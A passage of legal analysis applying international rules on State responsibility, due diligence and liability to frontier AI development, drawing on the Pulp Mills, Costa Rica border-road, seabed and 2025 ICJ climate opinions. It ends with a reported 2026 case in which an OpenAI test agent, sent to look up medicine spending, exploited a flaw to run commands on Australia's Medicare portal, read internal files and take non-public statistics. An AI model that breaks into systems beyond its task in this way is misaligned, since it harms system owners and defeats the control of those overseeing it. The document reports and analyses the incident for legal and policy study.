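Since the two governments could not agree on compensation, the Court fixed the amount on 2 February 2018, the first time it had done so for environmental damage. Nicaragua had felled nearly 300 trees and cleared 6.19 hectares of vegetation, as JURIST's *UN court* (2018) reported. Costa Rica asked for about $6.7 million and received $378,890.59. The Court awarded $120,000 for the loss of what the wetland had provided, such as timber and clean air, $2,708.39 for restoring it, $236,032.16 for Costa Rica's expenses and $20,150.04 in interest.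 The expenses included satellite images and police flights to monitor Nicaragua. By contrast, the tribunal in the Trail case had refused the United States the cost of its investigations because the convention did not cover it. Nicaragua paid on 8 March 2018, according to ESCR-Net.

In *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2018), the International Court of Justice awarded compensation only for a wrongful act, describing it as payment for damage from "unlawful activities". It awarded nothing for the dredging, the road or the pulp mill. Step 2 of the argument assumes that dangerous but lawful projects are matters for compensation, but the only payment for a lawful project in these four disputes came from Canada, which had agreed to it by treaty.

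### Why procedural breaches are easier to prove

Argentina could prove its procedural claim by comparing the date of the permit with the date of the notice to the river commission. Nicaragua had to show that the road was risky and that Costa Rica had not assessed it beforehand. Neither claim required proof of harm. For the substantive claims, each country had to show that the project had caused significant harm in a river that also carried farm run-off, sewage or natural sediment.

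The same difference would probably appear in a dispute over AI. A claimant might use published test results and government statements to show that informed people saw a risk, and then ask for the assessment that should have preceded the training run. Proving that a particular model had damaged a power grid would be much harder. But a military AI programme, unlike a pulp mill, might have no published permit, and nobody could date a breach without knowing that the run had taken place.

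It is also unsettled whether a procedural failure should count as a breach of the duty of prevention when no harm results, as Brunnée and Schrijver (2023) note in *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Global Commons*, an interim report for the Institute of International Law. They observe that the Court treats assessment and notification as part of the care a State owes, but does not seem to regard a failure to take these steps as a violation of the harm prevention rule unless harm results. Judge Joan Donoghue, in a separate opinion in the 2015 case, thought that a State could be responsible for a lack of care at the planning stage even if its neighbour suffered no material damage.

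Her view seems better, since a duty to take care against a risk means little if nobody can complain until the harm has happened. But a worried government doesn't need to win this argument, because the Court found Costa Rica in breach of the duty to assess even though the road had done no significant harm. Failing to assess is therefore a wrongful act whichever view is right, and that is enough for step 3.

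It is less clear whether the duty to assess extends to AI. In 2015 the Court described the duty as covering "proposed activities which may have a significant adverse impact" across a border, not only industrial plants. This wording could include a training run. However, the Court was discussing environmental damage, and a defending government would argue that a power grid failure does not qualify.

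### What such a breach could justify

If a State licensed a frontier training run without assessing the danger abroad, and a court would find this to be a breach, a neighbouring State could claim to be injured and consider countermeasures, which must be commensurate with the injury. The defending State would cite Pulp Mills and the border road case. If a declaration was enough to repair those breaches, freezing a central bank's assets would look excessive.

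The comparison has limits. The Court was choosing a remedy for past breaches that had caused no proven damage, while a State takes countermeasures to end a continuing breach. Failing to assess a road that might muddy a river is also much less serious than failing to assess an AI system that might disable hospitals in several countries. A neighbouring State could therefore probably justify a stronger response in the AI case, if it could show that the danger was real.

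The neighbour could still demand little. It might suspend a scientific cooperation treaty until the other State had assessed the risk and consulted about it, but the training run could then go ahead over the neighbour's objections, as the mill did. The neighbour would have gained information and some delay.

The neighbour would also have to act quickly. The Court took four years to decide Pulp Mills, and the Trail dispute lasted about fifteen years, but a training run may be over in months. After that, the neighbour may have little left to demand for the missing assessment except an apology. In its commentary on the Articles on State Responsibility, the ILC thought it highly unlikely that a State could face countermeasures merely for refusing to apologise once it had ended its breach and paid compensation. If the developer went on to release the model or train a larger one, the neighbour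 could ask for an assessment of that step instead.

Sabotaging an AI project would be very hard to defend as a countermeasure. The Court declined to order Uruguay to dismantle a mill over its late notice to Argentina, so Argentina could hardly have claimed a right to destroy the mill. Countermeasures should also be reversible as far as possible, and a sabotaged training run may be impossible to restore.

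People on the Argentine side protested the mills by blocking roads and bridges into Uruguay. Argentina let the blockades continue, citing the protesters' freedom of expression. In September 2006 an arbitral tribunal of Mercosur, the regional trade bloc, found that Argentina had broken its trade obligations by failing to take appropriate measures against the blockades. The protesters were private people, but Argentina was responsible for its own inaction, just as Uruguay was responsible for its late notice about mills that private companies were building.

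## The 2025 climate opinion of the International Court of Justice

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised the UN General Assembly on what States owe one another over climate change. The river cases each concerned one project and one neighbour, whereas climate change comes from countless lawful and useful activities, many of them private, and all States both contribute to it and suffer from it. Advisory opinions do not bind States, but this one is the fullest recent account of how responsibility works when lawful private business does harm across borders. The Court drew in places on a 2011 opinion about deep-sea mining, which addressed whether a State must pay for damage done by a company it had supervised properly.

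### Mining companies on the deep seabed

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to mine the seabed beyond national waters needs a State to sponsor it. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates this mining, asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) how far the sponsor is liable if the company breaks the rules. In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the Chamber rejected strict liability and held that a sponsor is liable only for its own failures. A sponsor that has passed suitable laws and enforced them with due diligence is not liable for what the company does.

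This leaves some damage uncompensated. Suppose a mining company causes $50 million of damage and can pay only $20 million. If the sponsor supervised it properly, nobody else owes the other $30 million. The result is the same if the sponsor was careless but its carelessness did not cause the damage, for instance if it skipped an inspection that would not have found the fault. Some States told the Chamber that the sponsor should cover the shortfall, and others disagreed. The Chamber held that the Convention did not allow for such a duty, and suggested that the Authority consider setting up a trust fund.

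Customary law could not fill the gap either. The Chamber knew of the ILC's work on lawful activities, but wrote that these efforts "have not yet resulted in provisions entailing State liability for lawful acts". The ILC had finished its Loss Allocation Principles five years earlier. Step 2 of the argument about AI treats dangerous but lawful activities as a matter for compensation. If the Chamber was right, a State that has taken all the care the law requires owes no compensation under customary law, and its neighbours can claim only from the company. The Chamber added that the law on liability might develop.

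Under the Convention, a sponsoring State is liable only if there is damage. The Chamber called this an exception to customary law, under which a State can be responsible for failing to meet its obligations even if no material damage results. The sponsoring State also has some obligations of its own, such as assisting the Authority, and cannot excuse a failure to meet them by showing that it supervised the company well.

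Poor States had no general exemption either. The Chamber feared that companies from rich countries would otherwise set up subsidiaries in poor ones to escape strict controls, and it warned against sponsoring States "of convenience". It accepted that the duty to take precautions might be stricter for developed States, but thought that a State's actual scientific and technical capability in the relevant field was what mattered. A country that attracts AI developers by promising not to inspect them would face the same objection. Duncan French (2011), in *From the Depths*, argued that the opinion was relevant to general international law as well as to the seabed.

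### What the Court required of States

The International Court of Justice repeated almost verbatim the 2011 opinion's statement that a State fails in its due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". The full text of the climate opinion is in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025).

Participants generally agreed that States have a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, and most thought it applied to the climate. Others argued that it covered only direct cross-border harm, such as the fumes from the Trail smelter. The Court disagreed, because in 1996 it had described the duty as protecting areas beyond any State's control. It also held that a risk of significant harm may come from the combined effects of many acts, even if each State's share is difficult to identify.

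The Court describes due diligence largely as the ILC did in 2001, and agrees that a State may have to take precautions before there is full scientific certainty. For climate change, the Court called the standard "stringent". A State must regulate both public and private operators, enforce its rules, seek the scientific information it needs to judge the danger, and use readily available technology to reduce that danger.

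Under the opinion, as in the ILC's text, the required care rises with the danger. The Court thought the risk to the climate was "indisputably established", and it relied heavily on reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. It allowed for differences in States' means but not for undue delay.

### Breach of duty, not emissions

Some States made an objection similar to step 1 of the argument about AI, that emitting greenhouse gases is not in itself an internationally wrongful act. They also argued that States are not responsible for the emissions of private companies, and that it is difficult to hold any one State responsible when there are so many contributors.

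The Court agreed that greenhouse gas (GHG) emissions are not wrongful in themselves, but this did not help those States. The Court said the wrongful act is "not the emission of GHGs per se" but the breach of a State's obligations to protect the climate. A State may commit such a breach by failing to take appropriate action, including through fossil fuel production and consumption, exploration licences and subsidies.

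Suppose a government licenses a private company to drill for oil and sets no limits on its emissions. The company's conduct is not attributable to the State, but the Court saw no need to attribute it, because the State itself granted the licence and failed to regulate the company. The Court also held that an injured State may pursue one responsible State without pursuing all the others.

In 2001 the ILC distinguished between a permitted activity and a State's handling of it, and the Court has now applied much the same distinction to a legal and valuable industry. If the same reasoning applies to AI, a government cannot defend itself simply by showing that training large models is lawful. However, the Court wrote only that a State's failures in handling such an industry "may" be wrongful, and it did not find any particular State in breach.

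The opinion also helps clarify when a State becomes responsible. The Court explained that responsibility requires a wrongful act attributable to a State, "whether the act causes harm or not". Its examples of wrongful acts include failing to regulate emissions and failing to carry out environmental impact assessments. This is hard to reconcile with Coco and Dias's view that a breach requires uncompensated harm.

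But the General Assembly had asked about States that had already caused significant harm, and the Court declined to say when a breach of these obligations begins, because that depends on the facts of each case. A government defending its AI programme could argue that the Court was only restating the general rule that damage is necessary for a breach of some obligations but not others. This argument would be stronger against a claim that the government's safety rules were too weak than against a claim that it had made no assessment.

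### The argument that only the climate treaties apply

Several States wanted the Court to apply only the climate treaties, chiefly the UN Framework Convention of 1992 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. They described these treaties as careful compromises that took priority over every other rule. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) attributes the argument to some high-emitting countries. These countries had much to gain from it, because under the Paris Agreement each State prepares its own target, and when governments adopted the agreement they recorded that its article on loss and damage provides no basis for "any liability or compensation".

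The Court answered that a special rule displaces a general one only if the two are inconsistent or if States showed an intention to exclude the general rule, and it found neither. The article on loss and damage encourages cooperation and does not deal with liability, so States that accepted it had not given up claims under the general law. The Paris Agreement's compliance committee is "non-punitive" and cannot decide whether a State is responsible. Several governments had also declared on joining the treaties that the customary rules on responsibility continued to apply.

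A defending government could not make this argument today, because no comparable treaty governs AI development. It might be able to if governments agreed on an AI treaty with weak duties and a committee to discuss them. But under the Court's reasoning, the treaty would not release its members from customary duties unless they had made that intention clear, and it could not take away the rights of States that had not joined.

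### Consequences, and the silence on countermeasures

A State must end its breach. The Court thought this may require revoking the laws and administrative measures that constitute the wrongful act, and using all the means at the State's disposal to reduce emissions. This is much more demanding than the outcome over the pulp mills, where Uruguay had given late notice but the Court refused to have a working mill dismantled. A neighbouring State that proved a serious lack of care over an AI programme could therefore demand more than the completion of a missing assessment. It might demand new safety rules, or the withdrawal of a licence for a training run that the government should never have approved. As under the 2001 articles, it could not demand an end to AI development.

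A State that claims reparation must also prove causation. Some participants had argued that causation was impossible to prove for climate change, and others that the Court should presume it. The Court rejected both positions and kept its usual test, which requires a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the damage. A country whose coast has flooded would have to show that climate change contributed to the flood, which scientists can often establish. It would then have to show how much of the damage is due to the State it is suing. If the extent of the damage remains uncertain, a court may exceptionally award a lump sum.

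The Court described the duty to prevent harm to the climate as one that States owe to the international community as a whole. Any State may therefore demand that a breach stop, even if the breach has not injured it. An uninjured State cannot claim reparation for itself, but it can demand that the responsible State compensate those who have been injured. If a similar duty applied to AI, a country with no AI industry could complain about another country's dangerous programme without showing that it was in more danger than anyone else.

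Whether that country could also take countermeasures is a separate question. The Court's discussion of legal consequences, which runs to about fifty paragraphs in the United Nations text, does not mention them. The closest it comes is the statement that breaches may give rise to "the entire panoply of legal consequences" under the law of State responsibility. A government that favoured countermeasures could try to rely on this phrase. But the Court went on to discuss the duties to stop the breach, not repeat it and make reparation, and the ILC's Articles on State Responsibility treat countermeasures separately, as a way of making a State carry out those duties.

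The Court did not address countermeasures, but the Assembly's question did not require it to, so little can be inferred from the omission. The opinion makes it easier to show a wrongful act, at least over the climate. A State would still have to meet all the other conditions for taking countermeasures, and it remains unsettled whether States that are not injured may take them at all.

### Applying the opinion to AI

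Several features of the climate case carry over well to AI. Most leading AI developers are private, as oil companies often are, and they work in more than one country. Governments approve their data centres and may help them with tax relief, land or electricity. A government that subsidised a developer without asking what its models could do would be in much the same position as one that subsidised oil wells without considering emissions. It also could not easily excuse itself by pointing to other countries whose companies are building similar systems, because under the Court's reasoning each State is responsible for its own breach.

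The analogy between climate change and AI is much weaker on the state of the science. The Court set a stringent standard because the danger to the climate was beyond dispute, and governments give unusual weight to the IPCC's reports on it. Researchers disagree widely about how likely an AI system is to escape human control, and a defending government would use this disagreement to argue for a lower standard.

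Its argument would have some force, but the Court also linked the standard to the seriousness of the harm. Nor did it let States ignore a risk until scientists agreed about it. So if there are plausible signs that a model could attack foreign infrastructure, the government should at least have it tested. Scientific disagreement would make it harder to prove that a particular precaution was inadequate, and harder still to prove that the government should have stopped the run.

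Another difference is that States report their greenhouse gas emissions and scientists can estimate each country's total since industrialisation, whereas nobody can calculate a country's share of the danger from AI. The computing power used in a training run gives a rough idea of the model's scale, but a smaller model with access to other people's computers may be more dangerous than a larger one without it. The lack of a measure would matter most for reparation, because a State that only wanted a government to start supervising its developers would not have to prove causation.

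If a single model did the damage, causation could be simpler to establish than it is for climate damage. Investigators would have to trace the accident to the model, but they would not have to divide the loss among all the world's countries.

The Court also thought that a State complying fully and in good faith with the climate treaties was probably meeting most of its customary duties as well. No such treaty exists for AI, so in a dispute over a government's conduct, both sides would have to argue from the beginning about which measures were appropriate. They could use technical standards, since the Court accepted that non-binding norms and recommended practices may help to define due diligence. For example, if leading developers routinely tested whether their models could break into computer networks, a government that let another company skip such tests would find it hard to explain why.

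The Court's approach to assessment might work well for AI. It accepted that States may use general procedures to assess the many smaller sources of emissions, but considered it important to assess particularly significant projects individually. A government could likewise have one set of rules for ordinary models and require a separate assessment of each frontier training run.

### Solar geoengineering

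Solar geoengineering, which nobody has yet deployed, is in some ways a better comparison for AI. It would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space, in one version by having aircraft constantly spray particles into the upper atmosphere. A single State might be able to do this alone, and the effects could include changes in rainfall, a disrupted monsoon and damage to the ozone layer. If the spraying stopped suddenly, temperatures would jump. No treaty deals specifically with the technology, and the harm is still in the future.

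Katalin Sulyok, an international lawyer at Durham University, argues in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?* (2025) that the customary duty of prevention already limits what States may do, because a State can breach it by creating a foreseeable risk of significant harm as well as by causing the harm. Many discussions of AI instead treat States as free to develop it until governments agree on a treaty.

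She divides the duty into two parts, repairing past harm and preventing future harm. Courts have enforced the duty to repair many times, but she acknowledges that no judgment has found a breach of the duty to prevent where there was no material harm. The border road case comes close, but Costa Rica's breach there was procedural. A State that wanted to stop a geoengineering project or a training run would probably have to prove that the precautions themselves were inadequate, and it would have no judgment to cite on that point.

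Sulyok has good support for thinking the forward-looking part matters more. She quotes the two dissenting judges in Pulp Mills, who thought that preventing harm, and not merely compensating for it, was especially important when the harm is irreversible. Permanently losing control of an AI system would be an obvious example.

It is less clear how much the duty forbids. On the most restrictive reading Sulyok sets out, States would have to give up any technology incompatible with preventing harm. Existing bans on chemical and biological weapons and on substances that destroy the ozone layer are weak evidence that customary law can produce such a ban by itself, because States negotiated the scope and terms of those bans in treaties. The 2025 opinion does not support this reading either, since the Court treated a failure of care as the wrongful act even for fossil fuels, whose harm is well documented.

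Foreseeability is also easier to establish for geoengineering than for AI. The IPCC has expressed high confidence about what would happen if the spraying stopped, and some scholars argue that this alone obliges States not to start. Forecasts about uncontrolled AI have no comparable backing.

Sulyok notes that it is also an open question whether research requires as much care as deployment. The distinction is fairly natural for geoengineering, because a small outdoor experiment releases few particles and can show whether larger ones would be safe. It is less useful for AI, because a training run that a developer calls research can produce the system that people fear, and the model may cause damage during testing, before anyone has decided to release it.

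### Due diligence beyond the environment

The climate opinion and Sulyok's article both concern the environment, so a government accused over an AI model that might disable a foreign power grid could say that it has no comparable duty to protect electrical equipment. The best reply is that the Court traced the duty to the Corfu Channel case as well as to Trail Smelter. Corfu Channel concerned naval mines, and the Court held there that a State must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other States.

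In 2024 Penelope Ridings, a member of the ILC, proposed that the Commission study due diligence across international law. In *La diligence due en droit international*, she also reads the Court's cases as going beyond environmental harm. She points out that States have owed due diligence to foreigners since the nineteenth century, and that it also applies to the protection of embassies and to armed groups operating from a State's territory. She includes the development of artificial intelligence among the newer fields where she considers due diligence relevant.

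Her account also helps explain why the ILC's existing texts are hard to apply to AI. Quentin-Baxter, the first rapporteur on liability, originally meant to cover every activity in a State's territory that causes loss or injury abroad, but the Commission limited the work to the physical environment. If it had followed his plan, there would be less need to argue about whether a cyberattack by a runaway model has "physical consequences".

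According to Ridings, Quentin-Baxter later stopped using the phrase "duty of care", partly because it suggested a test that a State could fail and so become responsible for a wrongful act, which was outside his topic. He evidently saw that a duty of diligence belongs with the rules on wrongful acts. When the ILC finished the Articles on State Responsibility in 2001, it treated due diligence as part of the rules that set States' obligations, with content that varies by obligation.

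This supports the idea that careless supervision of AI can be wrongful, but it does not settle how careful a State must be. Ridings writes that the legal nature, scope and content of due diligence are not well defined, which is her main reason for wanting a study. She also notes that the word "knowingly" in the English text of the Corfu Channel judgment, which states the basic rule, has no equivalent in the French. A government that had avoided testing its developers' models could use the English text to claim that it did not know of any danger. That claim would be weak if the climate opinion applied to AI, because the Court now expects States to look for the information they need.

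The ILC might eventually answer some of these questions, but its work on liability took from 1978 to 2006. A dispute over AI is likely to arise long before another study of that length is finished. The governments involved would then have to argue about diligence from cases on mines, pulp mills and greenhouse gases.

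## The OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government portal in 2026

On 24 September 2026 Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an AI agent had broken into a government website. An agent is a program that carries out tasks by itself, in this case by searching the internet. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had been running it in an internal test. No government had sent the agent and it seems to have done little harm, but it had entered another country's government computer system without permission. Lawyers can therefore apply the rules on responsibility and liability to something an AI system has actually done.

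### What the agent did

The agent's task was harmless. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), it was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was experimental and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

The fullest timeline is in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to Services Australia's portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Most accounts give the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States. The agent found that it could make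 the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password.

OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The agent also obtained statistics that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted data, or kept a way back in. Albanese also said the agent had obtained no personal details. These assurances are based largely on OpenAI's own review, and the government has not published the findings of its investigation.

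OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, during a review of past tests that followed its agents' attack on the software company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September by emailing an inbox for public tips. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later, and the Prime Minister's office heard of it only after nine days.

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). Information Age reported that he also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without the company's email. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five Australian government websites. It had also informed more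 than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

### How Australia classified the incident

On the day of Albanese's announcement, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet set up a rapid review. In the review's *Terms of Reference*, the department called the event a "cyber incident" that resulted from "mis-aligned activity" by an OpenAI model. It asked for advice on reporting rules, coordination within government, the duties of AI companies, the security of public networks, and whether existing offences and penalties were sufficient. It did not ask about the responsibility of any foreign State.

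Whether the intrusion broke Australian law is less clear than some reports suggest. In September, government sources told the broadcaster ABC that a breach of the law was unlikely, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Australia Tightens Control over AI after OpenAI Agent Hacks Government Portal*. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a compilation of press reports, described the access as "without breaking any current law". It also reported that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, which does not establish that no crime took place. The Associated Press still considered the question unresolved in November, according to Arab 48's Arabic-language *Breach by an AI Agent Pushes Australia to Tighten Safety Rules* (2026).

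On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations without publishing the report. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the most important ones. Under these recommendations, the government should consider making AI companies report safety incidents within a fixed time, and should look for ways to protect companies that report promptly. Officials should also consider new criminal penalties, including a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit this offence if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

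Albanese also announced a regulator with power to impose "significant penalties" (The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Companies would have to secure their models during development as well as after release, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation and quickly notify the government of incidents.

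Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence made 46 recommendations in its final report. According to *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, the committee wants evaluators to work inside AI laboratories with "employee-like access". The committee also suggests that companies training models abroad could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. These proposals are not yet law.

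The proposed offence resembles the duty of prevention in international law. The court would ask what precautions the company had taken. A company would not be guilty merely because its model broke into a computer, but it would not be excused because nobody told the model to do so. Australia is proposing to treat careless supervision as wrongful while leaving AI development lawful, the same distinction the ILC drew for States in 2001.

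### No reported claim against the United States

Australia seems to have treated the matter as one between a government and a company. Albanese raised it with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Albanese also spoke about it to the UN General Assembly on 24 September. That would have been an obvious place to accuse another State, but he called instead for standards to make AI work for people, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026). Three days earlier, Australia had joined more than 20 other countries in backing a call for control of the most advanced AI models.

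Neither that account nor the Reuters analysis carried by TimesLIVE mentions any claim that the United States was responsible, any demand for compensation or any countermeasure. Albanese spoke of "possible law-enforcement and legislative responses". Australian diplomats may have raised the matter privately in Washington without the press reporting it, but a public claim of American responsibility would have been a much larger story than the apology.

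The analysts Reuters interviewed were more interested in whether the United States would retaliate against Australia. Washington had already objected to Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and to its other rules for technology companies, and new AI laws could add to the friction.

### Whether the agent's conduct counts as American

The United States would be directly responsible only if international law attributed the agent's conduct to it. It does not on the published facts, because OpenAI is a private company that was testing its own model for its own purposes, and no report suggests that American officials ordered or controlled the test. The United States could still become responsible by later acknowledging and adopting the conduct as its own, but objecting to Australian regulation of American companies falls well short of that.

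Scholars disagree more about AI systems that a State itself deploys. Rohit Gupta's *Who Let the Bots Out* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) reviews their positions, mostly on weapons. The ILC's rules on attribution are hard to apply to these systems because the rules presuppose a human actor, whether an official, a soldier or someone under the State's control.

If an American health agency had run the same model on the same task, its agent would have had a mandate to collect statistics and exceeded it by breaking into a server. Bérénice Boutin would attribute a system's conduct to the State, through the decision to deploy it, if people direct the system, if it works within a set mandate and people can override it, or if it only assists human decisions. She would not hold the State responsible when a fully autonomous system exceeds its mandate. Paola Gaeta would, because a State official chose to deploy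 it. The two might therefore disagree about this case if the agent counted as fully autonomous.

Jaemin Lee thinks that AI systems may one day be so independent that holding their owners responsible would be problematic. He also suggests that a State could delegate authority to a system, which would then count as an organ or entity of that State. Magdalena Pacholska is sympathetic to that idea but accepts that it would be new law. Gupta rejects it for now because the existing articles are about people. He also criticises Boutin for relying on causation, which he says has no place in attribution.

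Under the ILC's articles, a State is responsible for the acts of officials who exceed their orders. Gupta thinks this rule covers the commander who approved a system but not the system itself. That seems right, but it would not help the State much. A court could still attribute to the State the human decision to give an agent internet access without adequate safeguards, and then ask whether that decision breached an obligation. If a State could avoid responsibility because the program is not an official, governments would benefit from supervising their systems less.

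None of these theories would attribute OpenAI's test to the United States, because no State deployed the model. They would become relevant if a ministry or an army ran the agent, or if a laboratory tested it on a government's instructions.

### Whether access alone violates sovereignty

Australia might say that an intrusion into a government server violated its sovereignty. States disagree on whether unauthorised access alone violates sovereignty. Masahiro Kurosaki, a Japanese professor of international law, describes the main positions in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), published two months before Albanese's announcement. The table applies those positions to a hypothetical version of the incident in which a State deliberately sent the agent.

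| Who takes the position | When an intrusion violates sovereignty | The Medicare portal, if a State had sent the agent |
|---|---|---|
| France, the African Union and others | Whenever the access is unauthorised | Violation |
| Japan, most Western States and the experts behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0 | When it causes physical damage or loss of function, or interferes with inherently governmental functions | Probably no violation |
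| United Kingdom | Sovereignty is not yet a separate rule here, so the intrusion must break another rule, such as the ban on coercive intervention | No violation |
| United States | Cyber operations may break international law "in certain circumstances", with no commitment to a separate rule on sovereignty | Unclear |

Australia could make an argument under the effects-based position in the second row, because running a public health insurance scheme is plausibly an inherently governmental function. But the agent read files and left the portal working, so it is hard to say that it interfered with that function. Australia could reply that a minister later asked for the data to be moved to another platform, though this was a precaution against a weakness the portal already had. One scholar whom Kurosaki cites would require only more than trivial harm, but a small test file and some aggregate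 statistics would probably not meet even that standard.

Kurosaki believes customary law is moving towards the strictest position. His main reason is that AI makes governments value things that can be stolen by copying, without damaging anything, above all model weights. If a foreign State copied the weights of an advanced model, the computers would keep running and there would be no violation under the effects-based test, although the loss could be permanent. He adds that frequent spying does not destroy a rule as long as governments deny it and do not claim a right to do it.

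The argument explains why governments might want a stricter rule, but it is weaker evidence that they have accepted one. Kurosaki acknowledges that States do not make custom by majority vote and that the practice of specially affected States matters. The United States and the United Kingdom are plainly among those States, and neither accepts the strict rule, which would also restrict their own intelligence agencies. Australia has a signals intelligence agency too, so its government would have to consider what that agency does abroad before condemning all unauthorised access.

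In the broadest statement in the table, the African Union condemns unauthorised access "by a State", so even under that rule the United States did not violate Australian sovereignty when a private company's agent entered the portal. Canada's claim over Cosmos 954 is the nearest precedent for treating an accidental intrusion as a violation, but the Soviet Union had launched that satellite itself.

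### Whether the United States took enough care

The remaining basis for holding the United States responsible would be a failure to supervise OpenAI. If the test ran on computers in the United States, Australia could rely on the Corfu Channel case. Australia would have to show that the intrusion infringed its rights, that American authorities knew or should have known of the danger, and that they did too little about it.

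The first of these is difficult because States disagree about sovereignty. A country that thinks any unauthorised access by a State is unlawful can more easily argue that its rights include keeping foreign intruders out. If only damaging intrusions violate sovereignty, there may have been no act "contrary to the rights" of Australia for the United States to prevent.

It is also hard to prove that the American government knew of the intrusion in June. OpenAI says that it did not learn of the intrusion until August, and no report suggests that American officials knew earlier. The attack on Hugging Face came a month after the intrusion, too late to serve as a warning. Still, Kurosaki notes that in June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries, which include the United States and Australia, jointly warned that frontier models were "fundamentally transforming" offensive and defensive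 cyber capabilities within months. The American government therefore knew that such models could carry out dangerous cyberattacks. It is less obvious that it should have expected a model to attack a health portal while looking up spending on skin medicines.

Australia could argue from the Court's climate opinion that the United States should have looked for the risk. Gupta thinks that a government sued over a rogue system would at least have to show that it had some domestic regulation in place. OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival American developer, acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to tell victims of their agents. This suggests that American law did not require them to warn a foreign government. It is little evidence of whether other American rules applied to the security of the test, which Australia would need to establish to prove a breach.

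The United States would have a good reply, because Australia was no stricter. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times that Australia had "no federal oversight of AI models". Under the 2001 articles, a complaining State's own standards count in the balance of interests. The comparison is not quite fair, because Australia has no leading AI laboratory to regulate. But Australia's complaint would be stronger after its own law came into force.

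The United States would also find it harder to plead ignorance after a second intrusion, so the incident may matter more as a warning than as a breach. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about its agents, its executives have apologised in public, and Anthropic has had similar incidents. If another American laboratory's agent broke into a foreign hospital in 2027, a court could reasonably expect American authorities to have asked how companies contained their test agents.

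### Harm, physical consequences and the operator

Liability does not depend on attribution or fault, so it might seem better suited than responsibility to an accident caused by a private company. OpenAI is easy to identify as the operator because it developed the model, chose the task and ran the test. The agent took actions that the company had not authorised, but the ILC's definition of an operator refers to command or control of the activity, and OpenAI controlled the testing even if it did not control every step the agent took. Identifying the operator would be much harder if thousands of users were running copies of a freely available model.

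But there is almost nothing to compensate. Albanese said there was no evidence of any harm, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes his deputy, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". Harm must be more than detectable to count as significant. Reading internal files and aggregate statistics does not seem to reach that level, especially if the Associated Press is right that the information later became public.

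The 2001 articles also require physical consequences, which copying data almost certainly does not have. The agent did write a small test file to the server, and that file is physically stored on a disk, but this is not what the ILC meant by harm to property. Coco and Dias's wider reading of the no-harm principle would cover extracting private data from another country. Australia would still have to show significant harm, and the agent apparently took no private data.

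Australia's most concrete loss is probably the cost of the response. Security staff worked through the night to confirm the flaw, the Australian Signals Directorate helped with a forensic investigation, and several departments took part in the review. Canada included search costs in its claim over Cosmos 954, and the Loss Allocation Principles count reasonable response measures as damage. But those principles do not bind States, and they apply to accidents that cause, or threaten to cause, the kinds of physical damage they cover. OpenAI could choose to pay, or Australia could try to recover its costs in a domestic court, where different rules would apply.

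The duty of prevention concerns the risk an activity creates as well as the harm that occurs. An agent that tries to get around a refusal might do much more damage if the server refusing it controlled hospital equipment. Albanese similarly said that the implications could be more serious "in other areas". If testing such agents on the open internet carries a real risk of physical damage abroad, the activity could fall within the 2001 articles even though this test caused none. The Medicare incident would then be useful evidence of the risk.

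Australia has lawful ways to press the company in the meantime. OpenAI has a partnership for a 612-megawatt data centre in Sydney, which still needs approval from the state authorities. Unless a treaty or domestic law prevents it, Australia could refuse approval or attach safety conditions. Neither step would need to be justified as a countermeasure, because neither would breach an obligation to the United States.

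### What one incident says about State practice

The Australian government found that a foreign company's AI agent had entered its systems, and it responded with a review, a planned regulator and proposed reporting duties. This response could be read, perhaps too readily, as a precedent in customary law. On that reading, Australia treated the matter as one for domestic regulation, with no wrongful act by another State.

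The Australian Signals Directorate's annual report on cyber threats, published in October, gives some support to this reading. According to AFP's *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat* in The Straits Times, the report described "unintended actions of AI agents" as a new threat and discussed state-sponsored hackers separately, linking some to China, Russia and North Korea. Australia evidently does not regard every intrusion from abroad as the work of the State it came from, which fits the ordinary rules on attribution.

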